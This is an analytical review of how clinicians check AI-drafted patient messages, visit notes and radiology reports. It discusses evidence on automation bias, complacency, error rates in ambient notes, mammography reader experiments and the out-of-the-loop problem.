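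According to the press release, physicians may also spend longer editing drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. This claim is based on an estimate, as the researchers did not time anyone. No clinician edited the test drafts, and the hospital did not allow the team's models to draft replies to live messages. The edit score counts adding a sentence the same as deleting one, although deleting is usually quicker, and leaves out the time a clinician needs to read the draft and check it against the record.

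The press release lists measuring actual editing time as future work. Tim Burdick, a physician on the team, guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit once clinicians need to edit less than 30% of the content, and that the team's training method could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. The warning about lost time may be right, but so far neither it nor the estimated saving is based on measured time.

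### Why low use and heavy editing are weak evidence of checking

At Stanford in the summer of 2023, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the AI-drafted replies to patients available to them (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*). Some of the busiest clinicians rarely used drafts, so the share of all drafts that were used was closer to one in seven. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a rate of 12% from one other deployment and 17.5% from another, where it later rose to 35.8%.

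Clinicians also edited most of the drafts they used. In the deployment where use rose to 35.8%, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If this is a share of all drafts, between one in 14 and one in seven of the used drafts were sent almost unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also reports low adoption and a near-universal need for edits.

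Clinicians can ignore a draft without having judged it, perhaps because a two-line answer is quicker to type, so the ignored drafts don't show that these clinicians were reviewing carefully. At Stanford, clinicians objected to the drafts' tone as well as their accuracy. Ignoring a draft keeps its errors away from the patient, but we can't learn from the ignored drafts whether the accepted ones were better or only looked better.

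An edit is just as ambiguous, because a clinician may shorten the greeting and add the clinic's phone number but leave a wrong dose in the reply. In the Biro simulation, several physicians edited each wrong draft without fixing the error.

Two clinics can use and edit AI drafts at the same rates but send different numbers of harmful errors to patients. Hu and colleagues cite a test on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the unedited AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 drafts with this error rate, use 200 and edit 170 of those. If the used drafts are as risky as the others, 14 at each clinic contain a harmful error. Reviewers at the first clinic catch a third of these errors and send nine or ten, while reviewers at the second catch nine tenths and send one or two.

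Time logs also leave it unclear whether clinicians check drafts. Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in the average time clinicians spent reading messages (113 seconds before the pilot and 118 during it) or writing replies (147 and 150 seconds). Most of those replies did not start from a draft, so the averages don't show how long clinicians spent checking drafts. In another trial that Hu and colleagues review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. They may have been checking the drafts, or may just have had more text to read.

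### What clinicians change in visit notes

Note-drafting software is usually called ambient AI. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. A program marked every changed word, and eight coders sorted the 713 edited passages by content.

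Most of the changes concerned clinical facts. Of the edited passages, 40% involved a test, procedure or order, 30% a symptom, 27% a medication and 26% a diagnosis, with some passages counting more than once. Only about 7% involved a change to certainty or tone. In one example, the clinician changed the dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg twice a day. In other notes, clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, or added "likely" before "due to". One replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction after a blood panel came back negative.

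So these clinicians were reading for more than style. However, Guo and colleagues sampled only edited notes, so we don't know how many notes clinicians signed unchanged. They also had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. When a clinician changes "cramping" to "cramping at night", the software may have left out something the patient said, or the clinician may have added something from an earlier visit. Errors that clinicians overlooked don't appear in the data.

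Other teams have asked clinicians to rate their own drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an ambient system for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for omissions, hallucinations and other errors. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit and report on their own notes. Such audits are an easy way to find common problems, but a physician who overlooks an error during review will probably overlook it in the audit too, so the error rates are best read as minimums.

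*For the record*, a review of ambient documentation by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), gives a rough idea of how many errors there are to find. It cites fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-generated notes and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, a clinician who signs 20 notes of 30 sentences each would have to find about four serious fabrications, as well as the omissions.

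### How much clinicians say they check

For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital early in 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. These regular users said they checked, on average, 70% of its outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Most used ChatGPT, mainly for letters and discharge summaries, so the figure does not describe ambient visit notes.

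The 70% is a share of documents, not of the text within each one. If an unchecked document is as likely to be wrong as a checked one, nearly a third of the documents with errors get a quick skim at best. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may know which documents are safe to skim, but the survey can't show whether they choose well. People also tend to overstate their own diligence, and someone can read every line of a discharge summary without noticing a missing diagnosis.

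Of the regular users, 64% had noticed at least one AI error that could have affected a patient. Some of the others may have used the tools on easier documents, and some may have missed errors. Those who had noticed an error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the rest. Noticing an error may have made them more careful, or they may have noticed errors because they were already careful. Users with more trust in the tools' accuracy reported checking less.

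### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

O'Kane and colleagues also cite a more encouraging finding that human review reduced the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that physicians at two US health organisations had dictated in 2016. The software only turned speech into text, and it made about seven errors per 100 words.

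Two people then reviewed each note. A professional transcriptionist corrected the text first, and the physician reviewed and signed it afterwards. O´Kane and colleagues do not mention the transcriptionists, who did most of the work:

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
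| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's review | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91%, and the physicians cut the remainder by about half. That is respectable, because the transcriptionists had presumably removed the obvious mistakes. The physicians also had to remember what they had dictated, and half of the notes waited almost a day or longer for a signature.

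One error got past both reviewers. A physician dictated an order for the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and the phrase was still missing from the signed note. The sentence made sense without it, but it now meant giving the opioid around the clock.

Zhou and colleagues could count such errors because they had the recordings, which they replayed at different speeds to make a reference transcript. Their method is still a good model for research on ambient notes, but their result comes from older technology. The 2016 software sometimes wrote "cereal" for "serial", which a reader can recognize as wrong, but a language model's mistakes usually appear in sentences that make sense. A clinic that uses ambient AI without a transcriptionist should not expect anything like the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

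### Checking a note, a message and an image

The Northwestern radiologists needed less than three minutes per X-ray. Clinicians who review notes and messages usually take longer and have less complete evidence.

In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted visit note. That is not enough time to replay a 15-minute consultation, so clinicians must rely mostly on memory.

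Having seen the patient is less help in catching errors when the doctor and patient needed an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two ambient systems on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One system carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. The systems carried over eight and ten of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language heard the same wrong version, so the note matches the doctor's memory. Checking the recording would also help little without a second interpreter.

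The person who reviews a drafted message may never have met the patient. Stanford routed messages to shared inboxes, and in gastroenterology each nurse sent an average of 247 replies in five weeks, compared with 19 for each physician or advanced practitioner. These nurses spent nearly eight minutes on a reply, while physicians and advanced practitioners in primary care spent less than four. Either may be enough time to check the record, but the published times don't show whether anyone did.

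Even the full record can't show how the patient feels today, so a clinician reviewing a message like the one about constant nausea may have to write to the patient before finishing the check.

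## Why do competent clinicians accept wrong AI output?

Most clinicians who accept a wrong draft know enough to correct it. All primary care physicians learn to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, yet 15 of the 20 in the Biro simulation missed it when the draft described a stomach bug. In a Nottingham experiment, experienced readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) found most of a set of cancers on their own but missed most of the same cancers when using software that had failed to mark them.

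People tend to look for less information once a system has given an answer, and to give that answer too much weight. Clinicians also rarely find out about errors in the drafts they sign, so little corrects their trust. But relying on AI isn't always a mistake, because a clinician who relies on a good system will often do better than one who ignores it.

### Complacency and automation bias

The standard account is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments on people working with automated and decision-support systems. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and the automated task competes with the manual ones for attention. A radiologist with a long worklist and a ringing phone is in that position, and checking a draft that is usually right is the easiest task to neglect. Automation bias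 appears in the decision itself, when a person follows wrong advice or does nothing about a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Suppose a radiologist signs a draft that omits a nodule. She may never have searched that part of the lung, which would be complacency, or she may have seen a faint spot and dismissed it because the draft didn't mention it, which would be automation bias. The signed report is the same in both cases. Complacency can also lead to automation bias, since a radiologist who doesn't look finds no evidence that would make her doubt the draft.

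In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias from complacency by the kind of failure. They studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance, and treated wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as the test of complacency. By this distinction, a fabrication in a draft mainly tests for automation bias and an omission mainly tests for complacency. A reviewer could be good at resisting fabrications but poor at noticing omissions.

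Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Practice alone does not overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. If these findings are right, telling clinicians to be careful won't help much.

### How an error gets past a careful reader

Several mechanisms can produce the same missed error, and they call for different remedies.

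**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia at the left base" before studying the image may spend the next minute looking for signs of it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes two experiments in which participants searched mammograms with the help of computer marks. They missed fewer cancers overall, with no more false alarms, when they searched before seeing the marks than when the marks were there from the start. But when the mark was correct, they missed fewer cancers if they saw it immediately (6%) than if they searched first (11%). The harm therefore comes from early answers that are wrong. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* notes that over-reliance is particularly strong when marks appear at the outset, as most AI drafts do.

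**Reduced search** can occur when the software marks nothing or the draft describes a normal chest, and the reader stops looking sooner. The reader may not notice, because people remember poorly where they have searched. According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people who had just examined a scene for three seconds had little idea which parts they had looked at.

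**Learned complacency** develops over weeks or months with a system that is usually right. Clinicians judge a system by the errors they notice, and they miss some. Suppose 4% of drafts contain a harmful error and a reviewer catches a quarter of these errors. In 500 drafts, the reviewer notices five of the 20 errors, so the system appears to be wrong only 1% of the time. It is reasonable to check such a system less closely, but then the reviewer notices even fewer errors and trusts it more. Paola Clauser, who heads female imaging at the Medical University of Vienna, warns in a related editorial that radiologists who are used to good performance may overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

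People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called the **vigilance decrement**. Unlike complacency, it doesn't require any trust in the system. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that undemanding work shrinks a person's capacity for attention, leaving less available when something goes wrong. If so, hours of approving drafts could be worse for attention than hours of dictating reports. But the theory is about underloaded operators, and a radiologist with a full worklist may be overloaded. The experiments in the rest of this section provide little evidence about the vigilance decrement, because they compare the effects of wrong advice with those of right advice or none, rather than performance at the start and end of a shift.

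**Rare targets** are hard to find even for a fresh reader. People who seldom find anything come to expect nothing and stop searching sooner. Radiologists already have this problem without AI. *Simple eye-movement feedback* cites rates of up to 30% in some subspecialties for missed findings that were visible in hindsight. As drafts improve, harmful errors become rarer, so reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of those that remain, even if they distrust the system.

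**The cost of verification** also affects how much people check. A check is worth making if

chance of a harmful error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

If 2% of drafts contain a harmful error and a two-minute check finds half of them, a clinician spends 200 minutes, on average, to correct one error. That is a good use of time if the error is a missed cancer, but perhaps not if it is a slightly wrong date. The clinician also has to spend this time while patients are waiting, whereas the harm from an error falls on somebody else and may not appear for months. Checking for omissions takes the longest because the clinician has to search the whole image.

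### Ten mammogram readers in Nottingham

The Nottingham experiment in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured what ten readers decided and where they looked. The readers came from the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100.

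The researchers knew from pathology results or three years of follow-up which women had cancer. They deliberately included many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases, marked a harmless area in another 14, correctly marked a cancer in 26 and correctly marked nothing in six. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Typical reader, out of 14 |
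|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% | Found 10, then 5 or 6 |
| Normal mammograms with false marks | Specificity | 21% | 39% | Cleared 3, then 5 or 6 |

Lack of skill can't explain this large fall in sensitivity, because the same readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier. The vigilance decrement probably doesn't explain it either, since they read the same number of cases each time.

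More surprisingly, readers did better on normal mammograms when the software wrongly marked them than when they had no software. This is partly because unaided readers did badly on these mammograms, which misled people as well as the software. A typical one wanted to recall 11 of the 14 women for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one case with three software marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The readers may have been reassured by a score of 35 out of 100, or dropped suspicions about areas the software had left unmarked.

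So the readers appear to have become less willing to recall women in both groups. That would lead them to miss more cancers in one group and recall fewer healthy women in the other. This single shift could produce both results, which would make them less different than they seem. However, the change was 32 percentage points for missed cancers and only 18 for false marks, so the missing marks probably had some separate effect.

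The effort of checking can explain that difference. An experienced reader can check a false mark by looking at one spot, and can reject it using what they know about harmless shadows. When a mark is missing, the reader has no particular spot to check and can catch the error only by fully searching both breasts.

### What the eye tracking can explain

The changes in gaze were small. On cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without marks, that is 11 fixations instead of 12. On normal mammograms with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds.

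Hall quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less and paused less often when the software failed to highlight the right area. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, goes too far in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* when he writes that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". One fixation fewer could account for the loss of nearly half of the detected cancers only if that fixation would very often have landed on the cancer. Many readers may instead have looked at the cancer and decided that it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to report whether the reader's eyes had rested on each missed cancer.

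Other eye-tracking studies also suggest that AI changes where people look, though not always by narrowing their search. In a Dutch-led study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, readers with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. RSNA (2025), the society that publishes *Radiology*, announced that AI had improved detection accuracy, based on a 4% higher AUC, a measure of how well readers' scores separate cancers from normal images. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ (Hall, 2025). Concentrating on flagged areas is efficient when the flags are right, but it could cause a reader to miss a cancer elsewhere.

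In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists who saw computer marks took longer and looked at more of the lungs, but they also found the abnormality sooner. So marks on an image don't always make people search less, and their effect may depend on the kind of image and how the software displays its results.

### The limits of a test set full of errors

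Two thirds of the women in the Nottingham test set had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. The researchers selected cases where the software failed, so it had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. The fall from 71% to 39% therefore describes what happened when the software missed a cancer, not how many cancers a screening service would miss if it adopted the software.

Even for those cases, the effect in practice could be larger or smaller. The software was wrong in nearly half of the test cases, so readers had good reason to distrust it, and they might trust it more in a clinic where it was nearly always right. The effect could be smaller because nobody in the experiment would be harmed by a missed cancer, and the readers had little experience of working with AI.

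Another weakness is that all ten readers worked without AI first, so we can't separate the effect of the software from that of reading the same cases again. Remembering the cases should have helped them find more cancers the second time, but boredom could have led them to miss more. A second group that read the cases twice without AI would have settled this. Taib and colleagues also tested only one vendor's product, and they describe their study as a pilot.

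They suggest that vendors should set their software to miss fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks. Median reading time was 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds for cases with none. Missing fewer cancers without adding marks is hard, because the obvious method is to lower the score at which a mark appears, which produces more marks. A vendor would probably need a more accurate model to achieve both.

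### The earlier experiment with invented advice

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues reported a similar effect in 2023. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings and deciding what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists time to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

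Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the correct category, but they still did so less than half the time.

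In the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product. This limits the experiment's use for estimating how many errors AI will cause in practice. But the high error rate doesn't explain why the radiologists followed so many wrong suggestions, because it gave them more opportunities to become suspicious.

A bigger problem is that the table has no unaided comparison, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice combines the help from one with the harm from the other. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and the right ones raised it by 20. A wrong BI-RADS category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, either.

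Experience may protect readers better against false findings than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI showed a false aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The Nottingham readers, who were also experienced, resisted false marks too, but their experience didn't protect them when the AI failed to mark a finding. The aneurysm study had only a few readers in each group, so this pattern is plausible but not established.

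### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Radiologists in these experiments may have been misled because nobody had taught them how AI fails. A team from Lahore tested this possibility with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with AI training each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came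 from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points. Use of the AI was optional, and the physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, so time pressure is unlikely to be the main explanation.

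These figures come from the preprint. A peer-reviewed version has since appeared, and Sánchez, who excluded preprints, made the trial one of the nine main studies in his review. But the trial is small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and the preprint's analysis included 44.

In the trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of training. We don't know whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether physicians who received partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

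General training would have a limited effect because a physician who has learned that language models make mistakes still doesn't know which of the six recommendations in front of them is wrong. To find out, they have to work through each case themselves, and the training doesn't make that any quicker. In a later trial, the Lahore team tested prompts at the moment of decision (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

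### Is it rational to rely on a system that is usually right?

Experiments with planted errors can make clinicians look foolish for trusting a reliable system. If a system is right in 95% of cases and a clinician working alone is right in 85%, the clinician would be right more often by accepting every answer than by ignoring them all. The clinician would accept the system's mistakes, as the readers did in Nottingham and Cologne, but patients would still be better off on average.

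Large trials support part of this argument. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, reviewed by Sánchez, screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was higher (80.5% against 73.8%), specificity was the same, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Some readers probably missed cancers because the software had missed them. If so, the software still helped readers find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

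The Nottingham result can be consistent with such a gain. Suppose the software misses 100 cancers among 1,000 women with cancer. If readers' sensitivity on those 100 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss 32 cancers they would otherwise have found. They still find more cancers overall if the software's marks help them find at least 33 more of the other 900, an improvement of under four points. But if the software misses 350 cancers, the same share as in the Nottingham test set, readers miss an extra 112 and need to improve by more than 17 points on the other 650. Whether relying on the software helps readers find more cancers therefore depends heavily on how often it misses them.

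Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 evidently ignored or failed to use a lot of correct advice. In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiology societies from several countries describe both this tendency, called algorithm aversion, and its opposite, automation bias. Telling clinicians to distrust the system could make algorithm aversion worse.

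AI suggestions can help physicians find the right diagnosis, but can also lead them to repeat the AI's mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI suggestions on the screen, compared with 62.3% without. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8% if they couldn't.

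Physicians often made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer, so that 38.8% is a useful correction to the other experiments. The same misleading symptoms presumably fooled both. Only the extra 17 points could be due to showing physicians the AI's answer, and that difference might be chance (P = 0.09). The overall improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the physicians without AI weren't allowed to look anything up. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

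The argument for relying on AI is a strong reason to use it, but a weaker defence of careless review. In the earlier example, the hospital's reviewers correct 30 of the 50 harmful errors in 1,000 drafts. If clinicians working without AI would have made 80 harmful errors in those cases, signing every draft unread would reduce the number to 50. But proper review, which the hospital believes it has, would reduce it to 20.

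The history of mammography software is another reason for caution about average gains. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, but that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He blames both the software and the way radiologists used it.

The most rational policy would be to rely on the system where it is strong and check it closely where it is weak, but a figure for average accuracy doesn't help a clinician do that. The Nottingham readers would have needed to know which unmarked mammograms deserved a longer look, but the software had left those mammograms unmarked because it detected nothing suspicious enough to report.

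### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

Some evidence from everyday care suggests that clinicians can use AI output without adopting all of it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients described their symptoms to PreA before seeing a specialist, and it produced a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. When patients had used PreA on their own, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41, a reduction of 28.7%.

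The researchers then looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's reasoning. They trained a program to distinguish notes on 576 patients who had used PreA from notes on 300 who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference between the groups in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments specialists recorded. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

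This result is good evidence against copying, but the study was designed to make copying difficult. To prevent pasting into the record, the researchers had the specialists read each report on the patient's own phone. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report and had to type the chatbot's diagnosis if they wanted to use it. In a drafting product, the text is already in the report, and the clinician has to act to remove it.

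Finding no trace of the chatbot's influence is weaker evidence that the specialists resisted it. Many of them evidently paid attention to its opinions, since 63 of the 72 who found it useful for decisions valued its diagnostic suggestions. The reports and the notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases, and clear disagreement was rare (2.8% to 5.7%, depending on the part of the note). For most of the rest, the specialist had left that part blank. With notes this sparse, a program could easily miss a real change in how the specialists thought.

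The trial also did not include planted errors. If PreA and the specialist would usually have reached the same diagnosis independently, their notes would look alike whether or not PreA influenced the specialist. To learn whether specialists accept wrong diagnoses from PreA, researchers would have to examine the cases it got wrong, which Tao and colleagues did not report separately.

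## What does a clinician lose by checking work instead of doing it?

To write a report, a clinician has to examine the evidence, decide what it means and choose what the next doctor needs to know. A clinician who edits a good draft can skip part of this work and still sign a good report. The clinician may then know less about the patient than the report suggests, which matters when the draft is wrong or a colleague phones with a question the text doesn't answer. After months of editing, the clinician may also get worse at working without a draft.

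Experiments with simulated control tasks give fair support to the idea that people lose awareness within a single case when they check work instead of doing it. The evidence that clinicians lose skill over time comes mainly from colonoscopy and is mixed.

### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The levels need separating because a pilot can read a number correctly and still misunderstand what the aircraft is about to do. Endsley's lecture slides from 2000 list the crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. It may have happened because the crew had entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

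Suppose a radiologist is editing a draft report on a chest CT scan of a 25-year-old with a cough. The draft describes a large mass behind the breastbone. Perceiving means seeing the mass and also that it narrows the windpipe, which the draft doesn't mention. Understanding means recognising that a mass like this in a young adult may be a lymphoma. Projecting means realising that someone will soon want a biopsy, and that a general anaesthetic could close the narrowed airway. A radiologist who describes the mass from scratch has to trace its edges and will probably notice the narrowing, but one who only confirms that the mass exists can do so at a glance and may miss it.

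A physician who signs an AI-drafted visit note has the advantage of having heard the patient. Suppose a man with heart failure says that he has stopped taking his water tablets and, ten minutes later, that his shoes feel tight. The software may record both facts correctly in different paragraphs, and the physician, who remembers hearing both, finds nothing to correct. But a physician who doesn't connect the two facts won't realise that fluid is building up or expect the man to be breathless within days.

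Even a draft with no false statements can leave its reviewer with a poor grasp of the case. The radiologist is more likely to lose awareness at the first level, because they see the draft before they look at the images. The physician is more likely to lose it at the second and third, because writing the assessment would have been another chance to put the facts together. Note-taking software may also improve awareness at the first level, if doctors listen more closely when they aren't typing.

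### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated system are often slow to notice that it has failed and slow to work out what is happening. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account, drawing on earlier research into industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. But operators who run a process by hand have a mental picture of it, made up of their own predictions and decisions. This picture takes time to build, and some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching and must suddenly take over has to act on very little information.

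Checking can add work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris gave participants a navigation task and different amounts of control over an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they follow a decision than when they make it.

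A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates this explanation by showing that good awareness and good recovery don't always go together. People again recovered badly from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the task for them. But their awareness was higher when the computer chose what to do, perhaps because they had more attention to spare.

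Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
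|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help during normal operation and hurt when something failed. The individual experiments were less consistent than the averages, with awareness falling as automation increased in five of the 11, not changing in four and rising in two. Rank correlations also give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how much worse its radiologists would do with a bad draft.

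Performance after a failure appeared to suffer most when the automation went beyond analysing information and started choosing actions (correlation −0.90). This would matter for drafting, because a mark on a scan is analysis, whereas a drafted report selects which findings to mention, ranks them and may recommend what to do next. However, only two of the experiments that crossed from analysis to choosing actions measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of the team that did the meta-analysis.

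Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simulated tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex real workplaces. Their doubt is reasonable, since radiologists draw on years of knowledge that students in a simulator lack. The experiments are a good reason to look for the same problem in hospitals, but they don't show how large it is there.

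### Is writing part of the thinking?

People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that, because of this effect, clinicians who use note-drafting software may remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves. It gives no data on clinicians to support the warning. The studies of drafting described earlier measured time, errors and the quality of the text, but not what clinicians remembered about the patient later.

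The argument that writing helps clinicians think is strongest for the parts that require a decision, because a clinician can edit a sensible AI-drafted conclusion without making that decision themselves. A physician who writes "chest pain, probably muscular" has to consider whether anything in the history points to the heart, and may notice that they never asked about exercise. A radiologist who writes a conclusion has to decide which of several findings explains the symptoms.

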